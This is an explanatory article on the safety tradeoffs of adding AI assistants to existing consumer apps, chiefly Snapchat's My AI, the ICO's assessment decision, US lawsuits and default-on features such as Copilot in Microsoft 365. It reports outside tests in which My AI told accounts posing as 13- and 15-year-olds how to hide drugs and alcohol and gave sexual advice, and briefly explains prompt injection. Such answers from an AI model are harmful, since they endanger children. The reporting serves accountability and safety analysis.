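# Safety tradeoffs of adding AI assistants to existing consumer software

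## How an assistant is built into an existing app

Since 2023, most large consumer software companies have added AI assistants to products that people already used for other things, such as sending messages, searching the web, writing documents, or watching videos. The existing product is the host app, and the AI feature inside it is an embedded assistant. The assistant may be a chat window, a summary above search results, or a button that drafts a reply. Some owners of host apps run the language model themselves, as Google does for its search engine. Others pay an outside model provider, as Snap, the owner of the messaging app Snapchat, has paid OpenAI.

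An assistant built into an existing app can reach people who have not decided to use one, unlike visitors to a chatbot's own website. For example, an email program may begin summarising a user's messages, and the summaries may draw on years of stored mail.

### The working parts

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions are good. The resulting program can summarise, translate, answer questions and hold a conversation. Its best-known fault is that it sometimes invents answers, which engineers call hallucinations, because the text it predicts as likely can be false. Hallucinations are as fluent as correct answers, so readers cannot identify them by their style.

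A model on its own keeps no record of a conversation, so each time the user types something, the app sends the model a full set of text and data, called the context. The answer depends on the context and on the model's training. The context normally opens with a system prompt, which the company writes and the user usually cannot see. It gives standing instructions on matters such as the assistant's name, its tone and the topics it should refuse. The rest of the context contains earlier parts of the conversation, any facts about the user that the company chooses to include, and the new question. Nothing in this design guarantees that the model will keep the company's instructions separate from the other text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants instructions in content that the assistant reads.

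Apps often add to the context through retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and inserts what it finds before the model answers. For example, *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how AI Mode, the conversational part of Google's search engine, breaks a question into many related searches and writes one response with links. In an office program, retrieval can search the user's own files and mail. The retrieved material makes some fabrications less likely, though the model can still misreport a page that the search correctly found.

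An assistant acts through tools, which are functions that the model can trigger, such as sending an email or adding a calendar entry. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. An assistant's access scope is the data it can read and the actions it can take. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, while one that can send email or spend money can also do things that are hard to undo.

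Users often don't know which model is answering them. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), 90% of queries to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, in October 2026 used a mode that chooses among several models for the best mix of quality, speed and cost. Two questions typed into the same box may therefore go to different models, and safety test results for one may not apply to the other.

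### Where assistants appear

In a messaging app, the assistant usually appears as a contact in the chat list, and the user writes to it as they would to a friend. Businesses are now getting such contacts too. Hale (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru* that in June 2026 Meta was rolling out an assistant for small and medium-sized firms in WhatsApp, Instagram messages and Messenger.

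Automatic summaries don't require a conversation. Google's AI Overviews, for example, appear above the ordinary search results for many queries, whether or not the person wanted a generated answer.

Office programs and browsers tend to put the assistant in a side panel. Copilot opens next to a Word document or Excel spreadsheet and works on that file. Browser assistants are moving from reading pages to taking actions. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) announced that Google's agent Gemini Spark would operate inside Chrome from the summer.

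On the social network X, the assistant Grok replies publicly when a user tags it in a post. Everyone who reads the thread sees the reply, including anyone it is about. A false statement there can mislead many readers and harm someone who never used the assistant, whereas one in a private chat at first misleads only the person who reads it.

The last common place for an assistant is the phone's operating system. Gemini on Android opens over whatever app is on the screen, so its host is in effect the whole phone. Google is giving such assistants a permanent spot in the Android interface. Pichai announced that this spot, Android Halo, will show the progress of tasks an agent is carrying out in the background.

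### The path of one My AI query

Companies seldom publish what happens between a user's question and the assistant's answer. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, is an exception because the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated it. My AI was the first generative AI in a major messaging platform in the UK, according to *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (ICO, 2023). The *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (ICO, 2024) gives the technical details, based on what Snap told the regulator in 2023 and early 2024. Snap may have changed parts of the system since.

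Suppose a user in Leeds asks My AI where to find the best Mexican food in town, which is close to the example in Snap's own risk assessments. Snap sends OpenAI the question along with a number of earlier queries, so that the assistant can follow the conversation (the ICO removed the exact figure from the published text). Snap also sends facts from the account, including whether the user's stated age is between 13 and 17 and, if the user has given Snapchat access to location, the city. Finally, it adds a system prompt containing its guidelines for how My AI should respond, which Snap calls "rules" or "prompts". OpenAI's model processes all of this and returns the names of some restaurants in Leeds.

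The answer goes back to Snap before it reaches the user. Snap compares it with a list of terms, and if the answer contains one of them, the user gets an error message instead. Certain queries trigger a different response that includes vetted information and self-help resources. If the user sends a picture, Snap's moderation models scan it first, and if they flag it, the user gets only a generic reply.

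A list of terms is a coarse filter because it checks only wording, and many of the problems a model's answer can have are unrelated to wording. The filter would let through a recommendation for a restaurant that closed two years ago and, most likely, a wrong answer to a homework question.

Snap also uses My AI queries for advertising. It runs its own model over them to extract keywords and detect commercial intent, meaning signs that the user may want to buy something. A question about where to eat could well qualify. When Snap detects such intent, it sends Microsoft the query, the user's age bucket (under 18 or not), a unique ID for the user and other metadata. Microsoft then generates an advertisement to suit the query, which appears within My AI's reply. The ICO doesn't mention a unique ID among the data sent to OpenAI, but it gives the user attributes sent there only as examples. Snap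 told the ICO that it also uses the keywords for advertising elsewhere on its service.

According to the ICO, Snap collects the user's IP address, region and user ID, the time of each query, and any name or personality the user has given the bot, as well as the question and answer. It also keeps "Memories", summaries of past conversations that it uses to inform later replies. A question about dinner may therefore involve three companies and leave a record that shapes future answers, although the user sees only a reply from a single contact.

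### What the host supplies

Someone who wants a separate chatbot has to find it, install it or open its website, and decide what to tell it. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in 2026, works this way. Meta (2026) told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent within a month and a half, and that email and calendars were among the services people most often connected to it. Users made each connection separately. An embedded assistant can skip most of these steps because it inherits its host app's users, settings, data and reputation.

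An assistant built into an existing app starts with that app's users, who can number in the billions. Pichai reported that by May 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had passed 1 billion within about a year. The Gemini app, which people open on purpose, reached 1 billion monthly users only in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google had launched it as Bard in 2023. Fortune (2026) treated Google's figures as a sign of how well existing products can distribute new AI features. However, Pichai did not define an active user, and for a summary that appears unasked the term may include people who scrolled past it. The figure for Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video on the page where it plays, gives a better idea of deliberate use. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that more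 than 140 million people engaged with it there in June 2026.

Microsoft's figures have a similar gap. In October 2025 Microsoft counted 900 million monthly users of AI features across its products, but only 150 million users of its Copilot-branded assistants. Paid use in offices is smaller still. Foley (2026) reported 15 million paid seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot in January, among 450 million commercial subscribers to the office suite, and Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million by July. That is between 6 and 7% of the 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats that Redmond (2026) gave for October in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. These seat counts exclude office workers who use the basic Copilot Chat without an extra subscription, a group that Microsoft described in January as several times larger.

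An assistant built into an existing app has the host app's mix of users as well as its large numbers, so one added to an app popular with teenagers is likely to be used by many teenagers, whether or not the company intended it for them. According to the ICO, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users in May 2024. They made up about 13% of My AI's monthly UK users in April 2023, the month Snap opened the chatbot to everyone. Among the paying subscribers who had it earlier, teenagers were about 35.5% of daily users.

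The app's existing settings also apply to the assistant. My AI gets access to the user's city through the location permission that the user gives to Snapchat as a whole. Someone who turned on location to share it with friends has also made their city available to the chatbot and to the company that runs its model.

A new chatbot starts with no user data, but an assistant in an email program or office suite is added to an app that already holds messages and files. Other people wrote much of this material and had no say in whether an assistant could read it. The company, and sometimes the user or an employer, decides how much of it the assistant can read.

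People who have relied on a search engine or a messenger for years may extend that trust to the assistant inside it. This effect, called carried-over trust, is hard to measure, and an app's design can encourage it. For example, *Investigation into chatbot*, a commentary by the law firm Anthony Collins, points out that Snapchat's My AI can respond in a group chat as if it were another user.

The boundary between embedded and separate assistants is not sharp, and companies are blurring it further. Google's Daily Brief sits in the stand-alone Gemini app but builds a morning digest from the user's inbox, calendar and tasks. In September 2026, Microsoft showed a single Copilot app that merges its assistants for consumers and office customers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*). Safety depends on how many of the four things an assistant receives without a fresh decision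 by the user.

### The case for embedding

The simplest argument for building an assistant into an existing app is convenience. A person watching an hour-long video can ask where the speaker discusses a point and jump to it, without copying a link into another program. Google also reports that people who use the AI features in Search go on to search more. That is clearly good for Google, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are good. AI Mode invites follow-up questions, and a person may ask one because the first answer was useful or because it wasn't.

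A second benefit is that the assistant can use the user's own material. With access to a project's files, it can draft a report on the project, not just explain how to write one as a general chatbot would. Microsoft makes this case for its office customers, and one of its examples is the National Health Service in England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff. By Microsoft's account, Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day in an earlier trial. Microsoft gave investors that figure without saying how the trial measured time, and it has an interest in the figure being high. Even a third of the saving would be worth having across a workforce of that size.

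Embedding an assistant in an existing app also reaches people who would never look for a chatbot. Some of them have the most to gain, such as those who struggle to write a formal letter or do not know what to type into a search box. Clicking a button in a familiar program is much easier for them than opening an account with an unfamiliar company. But the people reached this way are also likely to include many who know little about hallucination, so the benefit and the risk fall partly on the same group.

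Finally, an established company already has security staff, moderators and systems for handling abuse, which a start-up with a new chatbot may lack. Snap could put moderation models between its users' pictures and My AI. Microsoft said in July 2026 that Purview, its compliance software, had audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions, and that agents in its business applications work under the same permissions and audit trails as human users. These advantages have limits. An audit trail helps people reconstruct a mistake but does not by itself prevent one, and permissions designed for an employee who opens a few files a day may be too loose for software that can search all of them in seconds. Meta instead built a secure virtual machine, a walled-off computing environment, for Muse. It is working on a version meant to keep the contents hidden even from Meta.

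## Risk assessment and testing before release

The owner of a host app can use its security staff and moderators before release as well as after. They can question the assistant and review its answers, and trace which data leaves the app, who receives it and how long each company keeps it. They can also test whether warnings appear in the interface when they should and whether parents' settings take effect. Their assessment can consider who will use the feature, since an answer that is harmless to an adult may be unsafe for a 13-year-old.

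### Why testing the model is not enough

A company that buys access to a model usually gets one that the provider has already tested, but without the host app's system prompt, stored data, filters, interface or users. For My AI, all of these come from Snap, and each can cause a fault that OpenAI had no chance to find.

Some of the allegations against My AI are about faults of this kind. Snapchat shows people a pop-up with warnings when they first open My AI. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), a lawsuit against Snap, state investigators using test accounts found that they could restart the app and begin chatting without pressing "okay". The pop-up is part of Snapchat, so no test of OpenAI's model would have revealed this.

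In another conversation, a tester asked My AI whether it remembered the user's age. It replied that it had no age on file, and it kept chatting after the tester claimed to be 12 and then 8, although Snap sets Snapchat's minimum age at 13. A model has no access to a user's age unless the app or the user supplies it. If Utah's account is right, the fault lay in how the app and the model worked together.

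Tests of an assistant and the software it is added to go out of date, because a new model, a longer system prompt or a new source of data can change the assistant's answers.

### The four parts of a DPIA

UK and EU law requires a written check on the feature as a whole, at least where it handles personal data. A company must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and the law mentions new technology as a particular reason to expect one. Article 35(7) of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data protection regulation, lists four things that the document must contain. The ICO explained how it reads them in its decision on My AI:

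- **A systematic description of the processing and its purposes.** This covers what data the company collects, who gets it and how long they keep it. It also covers the wider setting, such as public concern about the technology.
- **An assessment of necessity and proportionality.** The company asks whether the processing will achieve its purpose and whether it could reasonably get the same result another way.
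- **An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms.** The company rates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
- **The measures planned against those risks.** The company records what each measure does to the risk it is meant to reduce.

The ICO takes "rights and freedoms" to include those in the European Convention on Human Rights. A DPIA for a chatbot must therefore cover harmful answers as well as leaked data. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the company's precautions, the company must consult the regulator under Article 36 before it starts processing the data.

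A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis, and Article 35(7) of the GDPR does not require a company to test the chatbot. In a 2019 case about South Wales Police, the High Court asked for "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". A company could meet that standard and still release a product that does not behave as intended.

Companies don't have to publish their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), and Snap was at first unwilling to show its own even to the regulator, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's decision describes five versions of Snap's DPIA, giving outsiders an unusually full view of how a company assessed an assistant inside its app.

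### How Snap assessed and launched My AI

Snap told the ICO that it first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI to subscribers on 27 February, at most about eight weeks later. Snap later wrote that it had waited until the technology was good enough, and named the release of ChatGPT 3.5 as the turning point. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about three months before My AI launched.

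Snap assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, in the last days before release. It held a series of meetings between 22 and 24 February, and a senior executive later stated that Snap had concluded at these meetings that every high risk, including those to children, was under control. Snap dated its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) Friday 24 February and released My AI to paying Snapchat+ subscribers the following Monday. A second DPIA followed on 13 April, and all UK users got the chatbot on 19 April.

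In March, Snap asked the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for a meeting, with My AI on the draft agenda. They met on 20 April, the day after the full launch. When the ICO then asked informally for the data protection impact assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating as it learned from the launch. The ICO formally demanded the assessment on 19 May. By 5 June it had unredacted copies of all four versions that then existed, and on 23 June it opened an investigation.

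In all four versions of its risk assessment, Snap marked the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" even after its precautions, and marked that risk as "accepted". That rating meant Snap should have consulted the regulator, the ICO, before launching. Snap said that its February meetings had settled on "medium", that someone had written the rating down wrongly, and that nobody noticed as the error passed from one version to the next. The ICO accepted this explanation, which a Snap executive had given in a signed witness statement, but remarked that Snap had repeated an important error four times in a process it described as rigorous. Even on Snap's account, nobody caught the error about teenagers, although the company prepared the document twice for launches that would include them.

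### What the regulator found missing

On 6 October 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until the company had produced a data protection impact assessment that met the legal standard. The notice's provisional findings covered all four parts of Article 35(7) of the UK GDPR.

The ICO thought that Snap had not properly described how it used personal data to choose advertisements, or how long it kept each kind of data. Snap had also not said clearly what sensitive information it would handle. The law gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as facts about a person's health, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and people were typing these into My AI. The regulator also found that Snap, when assessing necessity, had not considered how the information people are likely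 to give a chatbot differs from what they type into an ordinary search box.

Snap's early risk assessments were tables of one-word ratings with no reasons. The ICO said they left out the risks of advertising to teenagers and handling sensitive data on a large scale, and the risk that users, especially younger ones, would not understand what happened to their data. Snap had written that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the versions it completed before each of the two launches listed no precautions specific to that group.

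In three of the early DPIAs, Snap also relied on an in-app notice telling people not to share confidential or sensitive information. It moved that instruction to a support page in 2023 without recording why. Snap also stated in the DPIAs that company policies had virtually eliminated the risk of someone tracking conversations, but did not describe those policies. Snap has said that its detailed privacy and risk assessments were in separate internal documents, so a reader of the DPIA alone could not have judged them.

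Snap sent the regulator a fifth data protection impact assessment on 22 November 2023. It traced the data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft. It gave retention periods of 180 days for the technical data attached to a query and the lifetime of the account for most conversations, unless the user deletes them. It identified seven main risks, including misleading or harmful answers, teenagers relying on the bot for emotional support, and the handling of data about people who had never used it. For each risk, Snap explained its ratings and described alternatives it had rejected. The assessment also covered the 15 principles of the ICO's code for online services that children use.

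The new document also listed measures for teenagers. Snap sends the model an age group based on the user's declared age or the age Snap infers, whichever is lower. It rewrote the notice so a 13-year-old could follow it, and added limits on help with homework. Parents could see whether their child was talking to My AI. In February 2024, about a year after the subscriber launch, Snap told the regulator that parents could also switch My AI off.

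The ratings depend heavily on the company's own judgment. Snap rated the risk that teenagers would not understand how My AI used their data as "high", then as "low" after accounting for its precautions. The ICO describes no experiment supporting the lower rating. For sensitive data, Snap rated the risk "medium" before and after its precautions.

### Why the ICO found no infringement

In its decision of 21 May 2024, the ICO concluded that Snap had a compliant DPIA as of 22 November 2023, which removed the grounds for the order the ICO had proposed. It also found that Snap had not broken Article 36, because the "high" rating that would have triggered the duty to consult was an error.

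The ICO's reasons on Article 35 all concern the fifth DPIA, which did not exist until My AI had been running for almost nine months, so the decision did not clear the launch. In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman notes that fines or reprimands for past conduct are separate from an enforcement notice. The ICO dates compliance from 22 November, although Snap's revised notice did not reach iPhones until 18 December and Android phones until 22 December.

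The ICO checked that Snap had considered the right questions, but gave no view on whether some of Snap's answers were correct. It did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for processing the data or whether it kept the data too long. It also made no finding on My AI's compliance with data protection law more generally, and it reported no tests of the chatbot's responses.

Snap's conclusion that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine looks doubtful. SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* cites a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34, in which 51% of AI users said they sometimes shared personal information with a chatbot. About 23% said they sometimes shared more with it than with the person closest to them. However, these figures don't compare chatbots with search engines, and SOMI is a Dutch foundation in a dispute with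 Snap.

In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), Stephen Almond, the executive who signed the decision, called the Snap case a "warning shot for industry". Snap paid no fine in that decision and never had to withdraw the chatbot. The investigation's results included a restored warning and a far better account of where the data goes, but they came after millions of people had started using the product.

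Companies may also learn to write longer documents instead of running better checks. Boardman summarises one lesson as "longer is better", and suggests that language models could help companies write the fuller reasoning that the regulator wants. Detailed data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) would then be easier to produce, but they would be weaker evidence that anyone at the company had thought hard about the risks.

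### Subscribers as a test group

Snap used a staged release, in which a company gives a feature to a small group before widening access. Subscribers had the feature for seven weeks before other users. Snap told the ICO that it sometimes releases features to Snapchat+ subscribers first to see how its most engaged users receive them. It later supplied figures on those subscribers' ages.

| UK group | Period | Share aged 13 to 17 |
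|---|---|---|
| Daily Snapchat users | Reported May 2024 | about 14.5% |
| Daily Snapchat+ subscribers | March 2023 | about 25.5% |
| Daily My AI users, subscriber phase | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | about 35.5% |
| Monthly My AI users | April 2023 | about 13% |

Teenagers made up a larger share of subscribers than of all Snapchat users, and an even larger share of the subscribers who talked to My AI. The middle two rows imply that a teenage subscriber was roughly 1.6 times as likely as an adult subscriber to use the chatbot on a given day, though this is an estimate because the periods differ slightly. More than a third of the people testing the product each day were teenagers, the group for whom Snap had recorded the risks as "compounded".

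The 13% in the last row is a monthly figure, so someone who tried My AI once counts as much as someone who used it every evening. April was also the first month in which every adult on Snapchat could try it. The 13% therefore does not mean that teenagers lost interest. The daily figures are a better measure of who used it regularly, but the ICO removed the later ones from the published decision.

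Paying customers are convenient testers because there are fewer of them, they tend to like the product, and early access is part of what they pay for. But these traits do not make them a safer group to test on, and they may not resemble later users. By November 2023, for example, Snapchat subscribers could remove My AI from the top of their chat list, while other users could not. A company that tests a feature on people who can remove it learns little about how people who can't will react.

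A test group with many teenagers could have helped Snap find problems affecting teenagers, if Snap had used it for that. Snap was warned of such problems anyway on 14 March, two weeks into the subscriber phase, when the Washington Post published the results of its own tests, which the Utah Division of Consumer Protection recounts in its complaint. Using accounts with listed ages of 15 and 13, a reporter found that My AI told the supposed 15-year-old how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent and gave the supposed 13-year-old advice about a sexual encounter with an adult. According to Utah, Snap publicly attributed the results to the technology being experimental.

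Snap opened My AI to everyone five weeks later. It may have changed the system prompt or the filters before then. Even so, its data protection impact assessment of 13 April, written a month after the Post's article, still had no measures specific to children. A staged release is meant to produce evidence for deciding whether to widen access, but the written assessment behind this decision did not account for what the Post had reported.

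### The lawsuits over the launch

Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025. Most of the case is about Snapchat itself, including disappearing messages and features that the state calls addictive. Utah also alleges that Snap tested its My AI chatbot for an unusually short time and misled families about the chatbot's safety. The state says that in its own later tests, My AI gave a 15-year-old "user" advice on flirting with an adult teacher, and that the suggestions became sexual.

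Snap's internal messages may be stronger evidence about the testing, but Utah first filed its complaint with many of them redacted. It released most of the redacted passages in July 2025. According to News From The States' *Previously redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025), senior engineering managers at Snap had called the rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing, and employees warned that the chatbot could "be tricked into saying just about anything". The state's summary, in Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*, also includes a staff warning that the chatbot "hallucinates answers".

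These remain allegations, and a party to the lawsuit chose the quotations. The quotations do not show what the managers wanted instead, or whether better-informed colleagues disagreed. However, engineers who worked on the product were well placed to judge its testing, and their reported view fits the timetable Snap gave the UK regulator.

Snap replied that it had added safety and privacy protections to My AI since April 2023 and continues to monitor the chatbot. It also accused Utah of using the courts to impose age checks that a federal judge had already blocked. Snap had made that argument in its own federal case eleven days before Utah sued. Snap's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) relied on the constitutional right to free speech and on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many claims over content other people post. Snap applied Section 230 to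 features such as private messaging and recommendations. The Section 230 argument fits My AI less well because no other user writes the chatbot's answers.

The Utah Attorney General's *Social Media Litigation* page lists the state's suit without an outcome.

West Virginia followed with a lawsuit on 5 November 2026. *West Virginia attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths* (McElhinny, 2026) reported that the state filed close to the first anniversary of the death of a 15-year-old whom someone had blackmailed through the app. The chatbot is again a smaller part of a wider case. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state alleges that Snap rushed My AI to minors after only brief testing. The state also objects to the subscriber phase itself, which it says included thousands of teenagers and which Snap described as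 a way to "test new features at scale". The attorney general's announcement included no reply from Snap.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, referred a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Justice Department. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) quotes the agency as saying it had "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or was about to. The complaint is not public, so outsiders cannot assess that belief. Snap told Reuters that the agency "lacks concrete evidence" (*US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot*, 2025).

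The FTC voted three to none to issue its statement, with two commissioners absent, but the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) reported that two commissioners had stated their opposition to the referral. The Justice Department does not appear to have announced any action since.

At least nine states, including West Virginia, have sued Snap. Pennsylvania sued in August 2026, and Route Fifty's *Snap decision* (2026) counted seven states before it. The total is not limited to lawsuits about the chatbot. Texas, for instance, accuses Snap of misrepresenting the app's age rating and addictiveness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. The Kansas Attorney General's *Kobach sues Snapchat for deceptive practices that harm children* (2025) centres on the claim that Snap marketed an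 unsafe app as safe for teenagers.

### Staged release, outside testing and delay

One reason to release a product to a small group first is that testing can miss rare failures that would occur many times in a large app. If testers send an assistant 3,000 typical messages and see no dangerous answers, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of messages. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection cites a 2023 estimate that 150 million people had sent My AI nearly 10 billion messages. At a rate of one in 1,000, that would have meant nearly 10 million dangerous answers. Testers can find more failures by targeting likely weak points, but only real use shows what people ask.

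A staged release lets a company find failures while fewer people are at risk, but only if staff look for them during the trial and have the authority to postpone the next step. The company also has to choose the trial group by risk. Snapchat asks for users' ages, so Snap could have released its assistant to adults first. That trial would have missed problems that arise in conversations with teenagers, and it would have let in some children who gave a false age. But Snap could have looked for those problems by having staff pose as teenagers, as the Washington Post and later Utah did, before releasing the assistant to teenagers.

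Those two sets of tests also suggest that outside testing can require few resources. A newspaper with a few accounts found serious faults within about two weeks of the launch. Outsiders have no stake in the release date and may try things that the developers did not think of. But they need the finished feature, with the app's prompts, age settings and notices in place, so the company must trust them with an unreleased product. A handful of alarming conversations shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, so a company would want its testers to record how many attempts each failure took.

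The usual argument against risk assessment and testing before release is that they take time. In early 2023 companies were hurrying to add chatbots to their products, and Snap was the first to put one in a major UK messaging app. Releasing early can attract subscribers and attention, and it gives users a tool that many of them enjoy. A delay also achieves nothing unless the company uses the extra weeks to test.

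The ICO decision gives a rough idea of how long a proper assessment takes. Snap sent its fifth DPIA 47 days after the preliminary notice. The same work would probably have taken longer in February 2023, when Snap didn't yet have months of experience with the product or a regulator's list of what was missing. Even if it had taken twice as long, My AI would have reached its first users around the end of May.

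## Features switched on by default

A company releasing an assistant has to decide whether people get it automatically or have to ask for it. Snap, for example, gave My AI a fixed place in non-paying users' chat lists. This decision affects how many people the assistant's mistakes reach and whether those people agreed to use the feature, but not how often the assistant makes mistakes.

### How a feature can arrive

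An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on. Microsoft made Windows Recall, which saves screenshots for later searching, opt-in after critics attacked its original plan to turn it on by default.

A default-on feature stays active until the user finds the setting to turn it off, which can take some effort. In a guide to removing AI from popular products, the security company Kaspersky directs Chrome users to a hidden page of experimental options. Searching for "AI" there brings up about a dozen entries, which the user has to disable one at a time. Some default-on features can't be turned off. WhatsApp users, for example, can ignore the Meta AI button but can't remove it.

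Companies often raise the price when they bundle an assistant into a product that people already pay for. A subscriber who doesn't want the assistant may have to change plans to avoid the increase, because turning it off doesn't lower the bill.

A feature can also come back after the user has removed it. Kaspersky reports that many people have complained about Copilot reinstalling itself in Windows, though it gives no count, and suggests checking for it weekly for a couple of months. A company can cause similar annoyance without reversing anyone's choice by giving each new AI feature its own setting that is on by default.

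### How strongly defaults affect choices

Researchers usually measure the effect of a default by offering two groups the same choice with different defaults. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When participants had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Most of the gap therefore came from willing people who failed to opt in, and the opt-out result closely matched what people chose without a default. Opt-out rates won't match preferences for every product. If only 30% of an app's users would say yes to an AI summary, but 90% keep it when it is on by default, the 90% figure overstates how many want it.

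In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 comparisons of choices made under different defaults, with more than 73,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a yes-or-no choice, an effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 75%. Results varied a lot between studies, and the true average may be lower because journals tend to favour striking findings. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones. They also had more influence when people took them as recommendations, which people seem likely to do in an app they have trusted for years.

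Participants in these experiments saw the question, but many app users never do. In *Do Users Change Their Settings?*, the usability researcher Jared Spool (2011) described collecting the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users. Fewer than 5% had changed any settings. This was an informal exercise with old software, but it is closer to how people encounter an embedded assistant than a survey page with two boxes is.

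### What a default multiplies

Suppose an app has 100 million users who each get 10 summaries a day, and 1 summary in 100,000 is harmful, perhaps because it reverses the meaning of a message from a doctor. Suppose also that 1 summary in 1,000 helps someone notice something important, and that 1 in 100 people who get a harmful summary report it.

| Illustrative figures | 5% opt in | 95% stay on the default |
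|---|---|---|
| People using the feature | 5 million | 95 million |
| Summaries a day | 50 million | 950 million |
| Harmful summaries a day | 500 | 9,500 |
| Especially helpful summaries a day | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Reports of harm a day | 5 | 95 |

The average experimental effect would raise 5% only to about 15%, far short of 95%. A gap that wide is plausible only for a setting that hardly anyone sees.

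The default multiplies everything in the table by 19, including the benefits. A company could fairly argue that 900,000 extra helpful summaries a day outweigh 9,000 extra harmful ones. Whether they do depends on how bad the harm is and who suffers it. People who opt in probably want summaries more than other users do, and they may know more about the mistakes models make. If so, the average summary is worth less to someone who got it by default, and that person is less likely to check it.

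More users also mean more reports, so the company learns of a fault sooner. For example, a single fault that causes 1 in 100 of the harmful summaries would affect 5 people a day under opt-in, and the company would wait about 20 days for the first report. Under the default, it would affect 95 people a day, and the first report would arrive after about one day. In both cases, roughly 100 people would have received the faulty summary by then, so the earlier report would not reduce the number affected. If engineers then needed three days to fix the fault, another 15 people would receive the summary under opt-in and another 285 under the default.

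An opt-in period can therefore work as a staged release, even for a feature that will later be on for everyone. The sums are also based on both groups reporting problems equally often. People who never chose the feature may report fewer problems because they don't realise that a model wrote the summary, and then more people would get the faulty version before the company heard about it.

### The Microsoft 365 price rise

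Microsoft added Copilot to the home versions of its office suite, Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in other countries in January 2025. In Australia, the annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Existing subscribers would pay the new price from their next renewal, which was automatic for many of them.

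A year later, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court. It alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered Personal Classic and Family Classic plans, which had the old features at the old price, without Copilot. Subscribers were shown the Classic plan only after they opened the account page and pressed "Cancel subscription".

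The ACCC gives the example of a customer who bought a Personal plan on 19 April 2024. On 9 January 2025, Microsoft emailed the customer that it was adding AI features and raising the price to A$159. It emailed again on 13 April to say it would charge that amount unless the customer cancelled. The plan renewed on 19 April. Neither the emails nor Microsoft's blog post announcing the change mentioned Classic.

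The regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the cheaper plans to keep more people on the expensive ones. The ACCC says that reports from consumers were critical to the case, particularly from people who found the Classic plan while trying to cancel, and that it also drew on Reddit discussions.

Microsoft apologised by email on 6 November 2025, ten days after the ACCC sued. *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion* (Dudley-Nicholson) reported that subscribers who switched before the end of the year to Classic, the plan without AI, would be refunded the price difference on payments made after 30 November 2024. Microsoft also said in a statement that "we could have been clearer" about Classic.

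At A$40 to A$50 each, 2.7 million annual renewals would have brought in A$108 million to A$135 million more than the Classic plans. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* put the possible refund bill higher, at up to A$175 million if a large share of customers switched. Microsoft was unlikely to pay close to that, because customers had to opt in to the refund. Those who ignored the email stayed on the plan with Copilot and got no money back. Microsoft had corrected the information but didn't change the default, and it doesn't appear to have published how many people switched.

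### Microsoft's defence and the cases elsewhere

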